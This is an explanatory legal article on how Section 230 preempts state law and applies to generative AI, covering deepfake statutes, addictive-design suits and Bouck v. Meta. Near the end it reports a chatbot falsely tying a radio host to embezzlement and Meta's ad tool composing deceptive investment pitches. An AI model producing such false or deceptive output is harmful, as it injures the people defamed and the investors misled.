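# Section 230, State Law and Generative AI

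## How Section 230 overrides state law

Section 230, which the US Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996, protects websites, apps and other online services from liability for what other people post on them. Much of the law that an injured person would use against such a service is state law, including defamation, negligence, consumer protection and, more recently, statutes on deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people). Section 230 overrides part of this state law, an effect of federal law that lawyers call preemption. The extent of preemption matters for generative AI, software that creates new text, images, audio or video on request, because many of the laws aimed at it are state laws.

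Congress wrote Section 230 as part of the Communications Decency Act, a package meant to protect children online. The Supreme Court struck down two other provisions of the package in 1997, but Section 230 survived, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), an overview by the research staff of Congress. The section addressed a problem in the case law that Judge Jacqueline Nguyen describes in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a ruling of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Courts had held that services that removed some offensive posts were liable for those they failed to remove, which made it safer for a service to moderate nothing.

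### The text and the three questions

Section 230's central provision, subsection (c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars treating a provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." An interactive computer service gives multiple users access to a server. Courts have read the term broadly, and the Congressional Research Service lists Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist as examples, along with broadband carriers, web hosts, and even libraries and employers that offer computer access. Under subsection (f)(3), an information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. One company can be both, such as a newspaper whose website hosts readers' comments and publishes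 the newspaper's own articles.

Courts turn the sentence into three questions:

1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information?
3. Did someone else provide the information?

If the answer to all three is yes, the claim fails.

Suppose a man falsely writes on a town's online forum that a named dentist lost her license for insurance fraud. The dentist can sue him for defamation under state law, and Section 230 does not protect him because he wrote the post himself. If she also sues the company that runs the forum, Section 230 defeats her claim. The company provides an interactive computer service, the man supplied the words, and her claim treats the company as a publisher because defamation consists of publishing a false statement. A print newspaper that ran the same accusation as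 a reader's letter could be liable for it. If the forum's staff had repeated the accusation in their own headline above the post, the company would be responsible for the headline.

The result is the same even if the dentist complained and the company ignored her, under the most influential early case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Kenneth Zeran sued America Online for being slow to take down an anonymous user's hoax messages about him, and the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the company. It read Section 230 to bar suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions," including decisions to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content. Other courts followed this reading, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2020 that the text supports far narrower protection.

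Most hard cases now depend on whether a claim treats the service as a publisher. The Ninth Circuit looks at the duty behind the claim, and Section 230 bars the claim if the defendant could meet that duty only by monitoring what others have posted. The court treats claims based on a company's own promises differently. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a suit over scam advertisements on Facebook, it threw out the non-contract claims but revived the contract-based ones. Law professor Eric Goldman reports and criticizes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*.

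Suits over product design are even harder to resolve. Nevada's supreme court applies Section 230 only to claims about the content of posts, so it lets the state sue over features such as endless scrolling. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for U.S. Supreme Court review, argues that choosing how to display other people's posts is publishing just as much as choosing whether to display them. By Meta's count, appellate courts are split eight to four, with Nevada in the minority.

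### When a host becomes a co-author

The definition of an information content provider includes the words "in part" and "development." Read loosely, these words would eliminate the protection, since every website helps develop its users' posts in some way. An enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit addressed this problem in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. It required each subscriber to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and it used the answers to decide which listings the subscriber saw. Two fair-housing groups argued that this violated housing discrimination laws.

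Under the court's material contribution test, a site helps to develop unlawful content, and loses its protection for that content, if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had written the questions, required people to answer them to become members and sorted people by their answers, so it had no protection for any of that. It kept its protection for a blank box in which subscribers could add comments, because it had not asked for the discriminatory things that some of them wrote there.

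A neutral tool is a feature that works the same way for lawful and unlawful uses, and providing one does not usually count as a material contribution. The court's example was a person who types a request for a white roommate into an ordinary search engine. The search engine helps with the search but adds nothing to the discrimination. The dentist's forum may likewise offer a spelling checker or a choice of fonts, which make the false post easier to read, but the falsehood still comes from the man. In each example, a person supplied the offending words or choices, so the test is hard to apply to software that composes sentences itself. This problem arises in *Bouck v. Meta* and other suits over AI output.

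### What subsection (e)(3) displaces

Subsection (e) sets out Section 230's effect on other laws, and paragraph (3) covers state law in two sentences. Under the first, nothing in Section 230 prevents a state from enforcing "any State law that is consistent with this section." Congress therefore did not displace all state law on online speech, and the dentist can still sue the man who wrote the post. Glynn's survey of the case law, *Section 230's Applicability to 'Inconsistent' State Laws*, which was written before Congress amended the statute in 2018, cites a Texas example from 2005. A federal judge there found a libel claim consistent with Section 230 because the plaintiff was suing only over statements that the defendant had written.

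The second sentence of subsection (e)(3) overrides state law by providing that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under a state or local law "that is inconsistent with this section." Subsection (e)(3) does not itself describe any forbidden liability, so a judge has to look to subsection (c) to decide what is inconsistent. A state law therefore gives way only where it imposes liability that (c) forbids, and the rest of it stands. Section 230 does not displace a deepfake statute that punishes the person who makes and posts the fake, but it probably displaces a clause in the same statute that fines the website for leaving the fake up. Subsection (c) does not depend on (e)(3) in turn. As Glynn points out, (c)(1) also blocks claims under federal law, which the second sentence of (e)(3) does not mention.

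The phrase "any State or local law" in Section 230 covers statutes and city ordinances as well as judge-made torts, so a legislature can't get around Section 230 by rewriting defamation as a statute with fines. It can still regulate what a service does apart from hosting content. Santa Monica barred home-rental sites from completing bookings for properties missing from the city's registry, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ordinance in *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019). The sites could comply by checking each booking against the registry, without having to police the listings.

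Section 230 makes no exception for state criminal law either. Litigants have argued that it should, but they lost in the cases that Glynn collects from Michigan, Pennsylvania and Tennessee. The courts reasoned that Congress expressly exempted federal criminal statutes and would have done the same for state ones had it wanted to.

The exemptions are these:

- **Federal crimes, (e)(1).** Prosecutors can enforce any federal criminal statute against a host.
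- **Intellectual property, (e)(2).** Section 230 neither limits nor expands it. Courts disagree on whether this includes state intellectual property law, such as a person's right to control the commercial use of their face. The Ninth Circuit said no in 2007 and the Third Circuit said yes in 2021, a difference that matters to anyone suing over a deepfake.
- **Communications privacy, (e)(4).** The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 and similar state laws continue to apply.
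- **Sex trafficking, (e)(5).** Congress added this in 2018. It lets victims bring a federal civil claim and lets states prosecute conduct that would also violate specified federal laws on trafficking and prostitution. State civil claims are not on the list.

The 2018 amendment also supports the courts' view that Section 230 can override state criminal law. If Section 230 had never barred state prosecutions, Congress would not have needed to amend it to allow some of them.

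### How widely to read "inconsistent"

Nobody seriously doubts that a state law making the forum pay for the dentist's injury is inconsistent with Section 230. People disagree about laws that come close to regulating hosting, such as duties to label posts or to report on them. On a narrow reading, (e)(3) displaces only laws that treat the host as publisher or speaker. On a wider reading, it also displaces laws that interfere with the policies in subsection (b), which include keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation."

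Other federal statutes also use the word "inconsistent", and the states' best authority interprets one of them, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. That act stops states from imposing liability "inconsistent with the treatment" of the same conduct under federal law. In *Jones v. Google, LLC*, a group of children sued Google and the owners of several YouTube channels, using only state law, for tracking them without their parents' consent. Everyone agreed that the alleged conduct would also violate the federal act. The trial court dismissed the case as preempted, but Judge Margaret McKeown's panel reversed (McKeown 2023). She wrote that a state requirement is inconsistent if it contradicts the federal one or stands as an obstacle to federal aims, and that a state law does neither if it supplements the federal rule or "require[s] the same thing". The Federal Trade Commission, which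 enforces the act, agreed.

Some of the reasoning in *Jones* carries over to Section 230. Subsection (e)(3) uses the same word, "inconsistent," and it expressly preserves consistent state law, which the children's privacy act does only by implication. But the privacy act tells companies what they must do, so a state can forbid the same conduct and add a remedy. Section 230 places only one duty on services, in subsection (d), which is to tell customers that parental-control products exist, so a state has almost nothing to match. Subsection (c) removes liability, and a state law that restores it contradicts that subsection. *Jones* is therefore useful to a state whose law does not impose liability that (c) removes. Its discussion of obstacle preemption may be more useful to companies, which can argue that a burdensome labeling law frustrates the policies in (b) even if the law never treats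 them as publishers.

States also invoke a presumption against preemption. They argue that when Congress legislates in a field the states have traditionally regulated, judges should assume that state law survives unless Congress clearly meant to displace it. States have long regulated defamation and consumer protection, so they say doubts should be resolved in their favor. The companies reply that Section 230 contains an express preemption clause, and that the Supreme Court said in 2016 that the plain wording of such a clause is the best evidence of what Congress meant to displace.

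*Jones* does not settle whether the presumption against preemption applies. In a footnote, McKeown assumed without deciding that it did not, but two pages later she relied on the states' traditional role anyway. The presumption makes no difference in the dentist's case because (c)(1) is clear there. It matters more when a law requires a host to do something other than remove content, as with the labeling duty in California's AB 2655, a statute on election deepfakes.

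### A defense, not an immunity from suit

Courts have long called Section 230 an "immunity," and on August 10, 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit had to decide what kind of immunity it is. The appeal arose from more than 3,000 lawsuits, according to *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits over child social media* (Mion, 2026). State attorneys general, school districts and families allege that Meta, TikTok and other companies designed their platforms to addict children. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Section 230 barred the claims about some features but let others continue. She was skeptical of the claims that the companies had failed to warn users, but allowed them "for now." Meta immediately appealed, and TikTok joined the appeal.

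A party normally appeals once, after final judgment. If a judge denies a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end the suit at the start, the suit continues and the losing side must wait to appeal. A narrow exception allows an immediate appeal of an order that conclusively settles an important question separate from the merits, provided that a later appeal could not effectively correct the order. The court decided the case on that last condition. A government official with immunity from suit meets it, because the immunity protects the official from the trial itself. A defendant with only a defense to liability does not meet it, because winning an appeal after the trial would still remove the liability.

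Meta argued that (e)(3) gave it immunity from suit, because "no cause of action may be brought" would be redundant if it meant only "no liability may be imposed." Nguyen disagreed. She reasoned that "cause of action" might cover suits for injunctions and "liability" might cover orders by state agencies, or that Congress might have repeated itself to be safe. The original House bill contained only the sentence saving consistent state law, and the conference report described the changes that added the second sentence as "minor modifications," which would be an unlikely description of a new right not to face trial. She also pointed to statutes in which Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit. She concluded that (e)(3) is "simply a preemption provision." The Tenth Circuit had reached the same result in 2016. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals without deciding whether Section 230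 barred any of the claims. It also denied Meta's motion to stop a trial due to start that week (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt*, 2026).

A host can still win on a motion to dismiss, but if it loses that motion in the western federal courts, it has no right to appeal until it has gone through the exchange of evidence and perhaps a trial. It can ask for permission to appeal earlier, which is discretionary. In the Northern District of California's *In re Apple Inc. App Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2022), the judge sent his own Section 230 ruling up for early review without being asked, but Gonzalez Rogers had refused Meta permission to appeal an earlier ruling. State courts follow their own rules. Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*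 (2026) reports that the Massachusetts court found immediate review appropriate and then ruled against Meta.

The critics object to the cost of litigation. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) argues that Meta can afford years of litigation but a small message board cannot, so the small board will delete lawful posts whenever someone threatens to sue. Mike Masnick similarly argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the statute protects speech only because it gets weak suits dismissed early. Both quote *Roommates.com*, in which the enlarged panel said that Section 230 protects websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles" and warned of "death by ten thousand duck-bites."

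That is a real difficulty for the ruling, and Nguyen never addressed those lines, although she cited *Roommates.com* several times. Her general answer was that loose references to immunity in earlier cases were not binding, because none of those cases had decided whether a host could appeal early. That is a fair answer on precedent. It also means the critics overstate the change, because the Ninth Circuit had never recognized the right they say it took away. Early appeals have drawbacks too, and defendants can use them to wear down the other side. Still, for small hosts, winning after a trial may come too late to be worth much.

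It is unclear whether Meta sought rehearing or Supreme Court review of this ruling. Its known petitions to the Supreme Court that August came from state courts. One is the Nevada petition, and MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported another from Massachusetts. Both concern what Section 230 covers, and a decision in either could change the line between publishing and design without addressing when a host may appeal.

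## California and Minnesota deepfake laws in court

California and Minnesota have passed three laws on AI-made media, each regulating a different party. California's AB 2655 sets rules for how large platforms handle deceptive election posts. Minnesota's election deepfake law penalizes anyone who spreads deepfakes to influence an election. Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification" applies to companies whose software makes fake nude images of real people. Companies have challenged all three laws in federal court, but only the California case has produced a ruling on whether Section 230 overrides the law.

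### What AB 2655 requires

AB 2655, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, applies to websites, apps and search engines with at least a million California users in the past year. It covers audio, images and video that someone has digitally made or altered so that a reasonable person would take them for an authentic record. The definition expressly includes chatbot output. The statute, reprinted in X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), gives platforms four duties:

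- They must remove a reported fake that shows a candidate doing or saying something the candidate never did, if it is likely to hurt the candidate's reputation or chances. They must also remove fakes of election officials and elected officials that are likely to undermine confidence in a result. The duty begins 120 days before an election, and the platform has 72 hours from the report.
- They must label fakes that appear outside that period, or in other election advertisements and messages, as manipulated and "not authentic."
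- They must give California residents an easy way to report such content, and answer each report within 36 hours.
- They must remove copies of fakes that they have already taken down.

The duties to remove and label reported posts apply only if the platform knows that a post meets the law's criteria or recklessly disregards that fact. The law exempts satire and parody but defines neither.

Candidates, elected officials and election officials who had reported a post could sue if the platform missed a deadline or gave an answer they disagreed with. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys could sue too. Plaintiffs could win a court order making the platform comply, but not damages. The law is still subject to subsection (e)(3), which bars inconsistent causes of action as well as liability. The state senate's judiciary committee had warned that a Section 230 challenge was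 likely.

### The ruling of August 2025

Christopher Kohls used AI to make a parody campaign ad in which Kamala Harris calls herself a "diversity hire." He sued on the day Newsom signed the law. *Kohls v. Bonta* (Pollard, 2025), a case summary with the court's docket, lists the suits that the court combined with his, including those of the satire site The Babylon Bee, the video site Rumble and X Corp., which runs the social network X. Kohls also challenged AB 2839, a companion law that the same judge struck down on First Amendment grounds.

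On August 5, 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 preempts all of AB 2655. Nobody disputed that the platforms were interactive computer services or that users had supplied the posts, so the case depended on whether the law treated the platforms as publishers. Mendez held that it did, reasoning that publishers take down content and that adding a label is like editing because it changes how a post appears. The reporting duty existed only to support the removal and labeling duties.

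Mendez gave a second reason for striking down the reporting duty. Paragraph (c)(2)(B) of Section 230 protects a service for "any action taken" to give people the technical means to restrict objectionable material, and he thought a state could not sue a platform because its reporting tool was inadequate. This reason looks weaker than the first. The paragraph most naturally protects a company sued over a filter it built, whereas California wanted to penalize platforms for not building a reporting tool. California also argues that a reporting tool does not let users block anything. X Corp. answers that it does under AB 2655, because a valid report obliges the platform to act. That answer is in tension with X Corp.'s argument elsewhere that the platform must use its own judgment on every report.

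The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, permanently bars the state from enforcing any part of the law against X Corp. and Rumble but leaves their free-speech claims undecided. A week later, the state agreed with Kohls and the other content creators not to enforce the law against any interactive computer service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment. California has appealed, and if it wins, the law could take effect again and the First Amendment claims would again be at issue.

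### California's appeal

The main dispute in the Ninth Circuit (No. 25-6138) is again whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers. California makes three arguments that it does not, and X Corp. quotes and answers them in its March 2026 brief.

California argues that a law treats a company as a publisher only when it holds the company liable for editorial choices. It says AB 2655 leaves platforms no choice, because they must remove or label any reported fake that meets the definition. X Corp. replies that someone at the platform still has to decide whether the post meets the definition. That person has to know who is running, what they really said and whether the post is satire. Mendez found that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections, although X Corp.'s tally includes 539 county and city clerks. X Corp. also describes a clip from the Kamala HQ account that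 cut JD Vance off mid-thought, which left his words real but arguably changed their meaning. At a hearing on AB 2839, which has a nearly identical definition, the state's lawyers would not say whether it covered Kohls's video.

X Corp. has a better legal answer, which is that Section 230 stops states from taking away a publisher's discretion. If California were right, a state could order the forum in the dentist's case to delete every defamatory post, and Section 230 would not apply because the forum had no choice.

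California also compares platforms to bookstores, which a state can punish for knowingly selling illegal material. Lawyers call this distributor liability. X Corp. points out that AB 2655 also covers reckless platforms, and that most appeals courts to consider the question have held that Section 230 protects distributors too. In *Zeran*, the leading example, the court protected America Online even though it had received complaints about the posts. But the Ninth Circuit has never decided the question, so this argument is probably California's best chance.

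California's second argument is that AB 2655 requires no active monitoring, because a platform can wait for reports. The state relies on *Calise*, where the Ninth Circuit asked whether a duty would require the company to monitor what others post. X Corp. answers that monitoring is only one of the things publishers do. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit barred claims where Twitter could have avoided liability only by removing users' posts.

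X Corp. adds that the law does require monitoring, since platforms must "identify" copies of fakes they have removed. The text is ambiguous. The duty arises "upon discovering or being alerted to" a copy, which suggests that a platform need not search for copies, but the law also demands "state-of-the-art techniques" for identifying them, which are hard to use without searching. California would have a problem even if it won this point. The Santa Monica ordinance in *HomeAway* survived because rental sites could obey it without changing anyone's listing, whereas a platform has to take down content to obey a removal order.

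California's remaining argument is that platforms would face sanctions for disobeying a statute, not for acting as publishers. It cites *A.B. v. Salesforce* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit let sex-trafficking victims sue a software company under a trafficking statute. X Corp. replies that every statute creates a duty to obey it, so on this view Section 230 could never override one. Salesforce's duty was to avoid selling tools and support to a business that it knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. It could have met that duty without reviewing any posts. In 2024, a federal judge in Texas rejected the same argument in a case about a law that made social media companies filter what minors see. This is California's least convincing argument, because (e)(3) plainly covers statutes.

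California also points to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law that requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images on request. The comparison does not help California much, because only Congress can make exceptions to Section 230.

The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. Under its existing precedents, X Corp. should win on the removal duty. Labeling is a closer question, because a label is the platform's own statement and the user's post stays up. Still, the platform becomes liable only because of what a user posted, and it has to review the post to know whether to label it.

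### Minnesota's election deepfake law

Minnesota's election law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in the period before an election without the consent of the person shown and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Unlike AB 2655, it does not set up a system of reports and deadlines for platforms. X Corp. also challenged this law, arguing that Section 230 preempts it. That claim failed in *X Corp. v. Ellison* on December 2, 2025, because X Corp. lacked standing.

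Under the rule of standing, a federal court can hear a challenge to a law only from someone the law harms or threatens. A company that sues before anyone has tried to enforce a law against it must show that it does, or plans to do, something the law arguably forbids. X Corp. had not shown that it spreads deepfakes with the intent the Minnesota law requires. To do so, it would have had to admit that it circulates fakes to sway elections, which any platform is unlikely to do. X Corp. did not face this problem with AB 2655, because that law's duties applied to any platform with enough users, regardless of motive.

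A court that finds no standing cannot decide the merits, so the ruling leaves open whether Minnesota's law is consistent with Section 230. If a prosecutor charged a platform, the platform could raise Section 230 as a defense, because none of its exceptions covers state election crimes. The hard case would be a platform that deliberately left up a user's deepfake because it wanted the other candidate to win. Subsection (c)(1) does not mention motive, so the platform would have a serious argument that it was only publishing someone else's content.

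### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's newer law targets the software. It followed a case in which one man used AI to make sexual images of more than 80 women he knew, three of whom testified to the legislature. The law passed with one vote against it, took effect on August 1, 2026, and carries civil penalties of up to $500,000. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it bans providing tools that "nudify," which means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The image must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it. The ban does not cover someone who uses real skill and judgment to make such an image by hand in Photoshop.

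Minnesota's law requires the maker of a generator to change what its product can do, while AB 2655 requires a host to look at what users have posted and decide what stays up. Minnesota argues that laws against spreading fake nudes come too late, because the harm begins when the software makes the image. It adds that more than half of victims do not know who is responsible.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on July 27, 2026, over the law's effect on Grok Imagine, its image generator. The court refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. In the second ruling, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the court noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue, which suggested that it did not really fear irreparable harm.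 The court also found that the balance of harms and the public interest strongly favored the state. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, requires separate proof of irreparable harm even in free-speech cases, so a judge can refuse an injunction without deciding whether a law is constitutional. The passages that the office quotes are all about harm and delay. The ban remains in force while the suit continues.

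xAI's motion apparently did not rely on Section 230. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office treated the motion as a First Amendment challenge and told the court that it could end its analysis if it found that xAI had no speech of its own at stake. If xAI had also argued preemption, the court would probably still have had to address that argument.

### Whose speech is a Grok image?

Minnesota's reason for saying xAI had no speech at stake could hurt other plaintiffs. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that Grok Imagine is only a tool and that any speech belongs to its users, noting that xAI's own complaint describes the output as images and videos "that users create." A company seeking Section 230 protection would argue much the same thing, because the statute covers only information that someone else provided.

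Minnesota takes its key quotation from a Section 230 case, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019). The Ninth Circuit held in that case that Section 230 protected a social network from a suit by the mother of a man who had bought fentanyl-laced heroin from another user. In explaining why, the court wrote that tools meant to help others communicate are "not content in and of themselves." An AI company sued over a generated image could quote both Minnesota's brief and *Dyroff* in its defense.

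That argument would probably not succeed. The First Amendment question is whether xAI expresses anything through Grok's images. Under Section 230, the question is whether xAI is responsible, even "in part," for creating or developing them, and a company can help to make an image without expressing an idea of its own. With a nudified photo, the user supplies a clothed picture and a request, and the software supplies the naked body that makes the image unlawful. Later in the same brief, Minnesota's lawyers argue that the process is so automatic that the human's contributions "are irrelevant." A court that agreed would find it hard to call the user the image's only author.

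Even if a court treated the image as the user's content, xAI would have to show that the ban treats xAI as a publisher. The state cites xAI's own evidence that it can switch off the nudification feature selectively. If so, xAI can obey the law without reviewing anyone's posts, as the rental sites could in *HomeAway*. xAI might reply that blocking certain images is a decision about what to publish, much as Meta argues about the design of its feeds. That reply works only if the images count as the users' content.

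## Whether AI output is someone else's content: Bouck v. Meta and the chatbot suits

When a chatbot answers a question, the AI company's own software composes the words. Section 230 protects the company only if the words were "provided by another," so it has to argue that they came from the user who typed the request or from the people whose writing was used to train the model. That argument may still fail, because a company that is responsible "in part" for developing the answer has no protection for it.

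No appeals court appears to have applied these words to generative AI. Fortune (2025) reported that no court had ruled on AI-generated content by October 2025, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called the matter "an issue of first impression" the following August. *Bouck v. Meta*, a trial judge's March 2026 ruling about software that writes advertisements, comes closest to an answer.

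### Three answers about one dentist

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Ruth Hale, the dentist from the forum, and she sues the AI company for defamation over the answer. Under the material contribution test, the result depends on who supplied the defamatory part of the answer.

If the chatbot quotes the forum post word for word and links to it, Section 230 probably protects the company. The man who wrote the post supplied the accusation, and the chatbot has done roughly what a search engine does when it shows an extract from a page. The protection would not cover a sentence the chatbot added saying that court records confirm the post, if no one else had written that.

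Or the chatbot might summarize a newspaper article. The article says that the state dental board investigated Hale for fraud and cleared her, but the summary says that the board found her guilty. The chatbot, not the newspaper, introduced the falsehood. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit gave a very similar example. An editor who deletes the word "not" from a user's message saying that someone did not steal a work of art makes the message libelous and loses protection. An AI company could reply that the court's editor acted on purpose while its software made a mistake, but the definition of a provider does not mention intent.

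An accurate AI summary of a false newspaper article is a harder case. Section 230 covers companies whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," and a summary is a kind of digest. The company would have a decent argument that the newspaper was still the source of the false claim.

Finally, the chatbot might state that Hale was convicted of arson in 2019, when he wasn't and no website says he was. The company would have almost no argument for immunity under Section 230, because nobody else provided the information. Its argument would be stronger if the user had asked for a news story about Hale's arson conviction, because the accusation would have come from the user. But the software would still have supplied any details it made up, such as a judge's name or a prison sentence.

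### The advertisements in Bouck

Joshua Bouck and other investors say they lost more than $300 million in a pump-and-dump scheme. In advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, financial celebrities such as Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, and Kevin O'Leary of the television show *Shark Tank* appeared to endorse free investment groups. People who clicked landed in WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy China Liberal Education Holdings, a penny stock. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) recounts that the price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025. The scammers' accomplices had secretly acquired 240 million shares and were selling them. When this became known, the price fell to 15 cents.

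Meta owns all three services, and the investors sued it for aiding the fraud and for negligence, among other claims. Section 230 would normally defeat such claims, because the scammers placed the ads. The investors therefore focused on three tools Meta offers advertisers. Flexible Format chooses an ad's images and layout, and Dynamic Creative mixes and matches components the advertiser supplies. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text. According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ads.

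On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything offensive in the ads. In response, Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had requested an ad from Advantage+ Creative asking people whether they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns." The tool produced ads with those words, but also a pitch the journalist had not written, which promised people "living paycheck to paycheck" steady weekly income from a "proven system." Seeborg accepted that the software would have written nothing without the scammers' "inspiration," but held that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta."

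The judge was ruling on allegations. Because Section 230 is a defense, Meta had to show that it applied, and the investors needed only to allege facts that put that in doubt. The Reuters experiment shows what the tool can write, but it doesn't show what the tool wrote for these scammers.

The investors might have struggled to prove the rest. In a later order, Seeborg said the crucial false statement was that Subramanian and other celebrities endorsed the groups. The scammers probably supplied that claim when they chose whom to impersonate. If Meta's software only added livelier wording around it, Meta could argue that it made the lie more persuasive without helping to create it. The investors could reply that a "proven system" was a lie too. To settle this, someone would have had to compare what the scammers typed with what the software returned, and the case ended before anyone did so publicly.

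Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over cryptocurrency ads that used his name and face. A California state court had dismissed his complaint in 2022, mainly under Section 230, according to Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*. Forrest amended the complaint, Facebook moved the case to federal court, and Judge P. Casey Pitts let part of it continue because the parties disagreed about how far Meta's tools determined what the finished ads looked like. The allegations in *Bouck* were stronger because they included newly written text.

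Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* offers one reading of *Bouck*, under which Section 230 covers material that a model repeats verbatim from its index or its user, but not material that the model makes up. Section 230 would then protect the company over the forum quotation about Hale but not over the arson conviction.

The ruling's treatment of knowledge could matter as much to AI companies. Aiding a fraud requires actual knowledge of it, and Seeborg thought a jury could find that Meta knew from the moment a scammer asked the tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects to his similar reasoning about Meta's automated ad review, because no one at Meta had specific knowledge of these ads. Her objection is serious because,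 if software's processing of a request counts as the company's knowledge, a chatbot developer arguably knows everything its users type.

### Suddeth, decided the same day

Seeborg also ruled on March 24 in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit by financial advisers whom scammers had impersonated to promote a different Chinese stock. The advisers' complaint said that scammers had uploaded the material, and it did not allege that Meta helped make the ads. The advisers argued that Meta "developed" the material by using algorithms to show it to the people most likely to respond. The *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) rejects that argument. Seeborg reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen to use the advisers' faces and invent their endorsements, and that Meta's targeting tools were "content neutral."

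The advisers also invoked Section 230's exemption for intellectual property. Seeborg held that it did not cover their federal false-endorsement claim, because that claim did not involve an established right such as a patent, copyright or trademark. Following the Ninth Circuit's 2007 decision, he also rejected their state publicity claims. People whose faces appear in AI-made ads will therefore find it hard to use this exemption in the western states.

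The two rulings distinguish spreading a lie from writing one, but the complaints differed more clearly than the facts. Both cases concerned the same company and the same kind of scam, and the *Suddeth* scammers may have used Advantage+ Creative too. Lawyers in later cases therefore have a reason to allege that AI wrote the ads. The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026) reports that the advisers instead dropped their claims about the ads in their amended complaint and conceded that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats. Seeborg heard arguments on Meta's second motion to dismiss in August, and it is unclear whether he has ruled.

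### How the Bouck suit ended

On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act. That 1998 federal law bars large class actions that use state law to allege misrepresentations in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Meta relied on the investors' own winning argument, saying that if it had helped write the false ads, the suit was about its own misstatements to people buying stock. The investors replied that the ads had only drawn them into chat groups and had never mentioned the stock. Seeborg said they were trying to "have it both ways," because the ads either mattered to their purchases or did not cause their losses.

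The dismissal leaves his view of Section 230 intact, and the investors may sue again under federal securities law, although Goldman doubts that they will. Another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same ground in July. Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reports that the investors in those cases have appealed. The securities statute would not block a suit by Hale or by someone suing over a fake nude image. They could still cite Seeborg's March reasoning, though other judges do not have to follow it.

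### What chatbot companies have argued

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to an embezzlement scheme. The error resembles Hale's invented conviction, so the case could have tested Section 230, but OpenAI did not raise that defense. OpenAI won in a Georgia state court in May 2025 on ordinary defamation law, arguing that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. A company can therefore defeat a weak claim without Section 230, though Walters's suit first survived a motion to dismiss.

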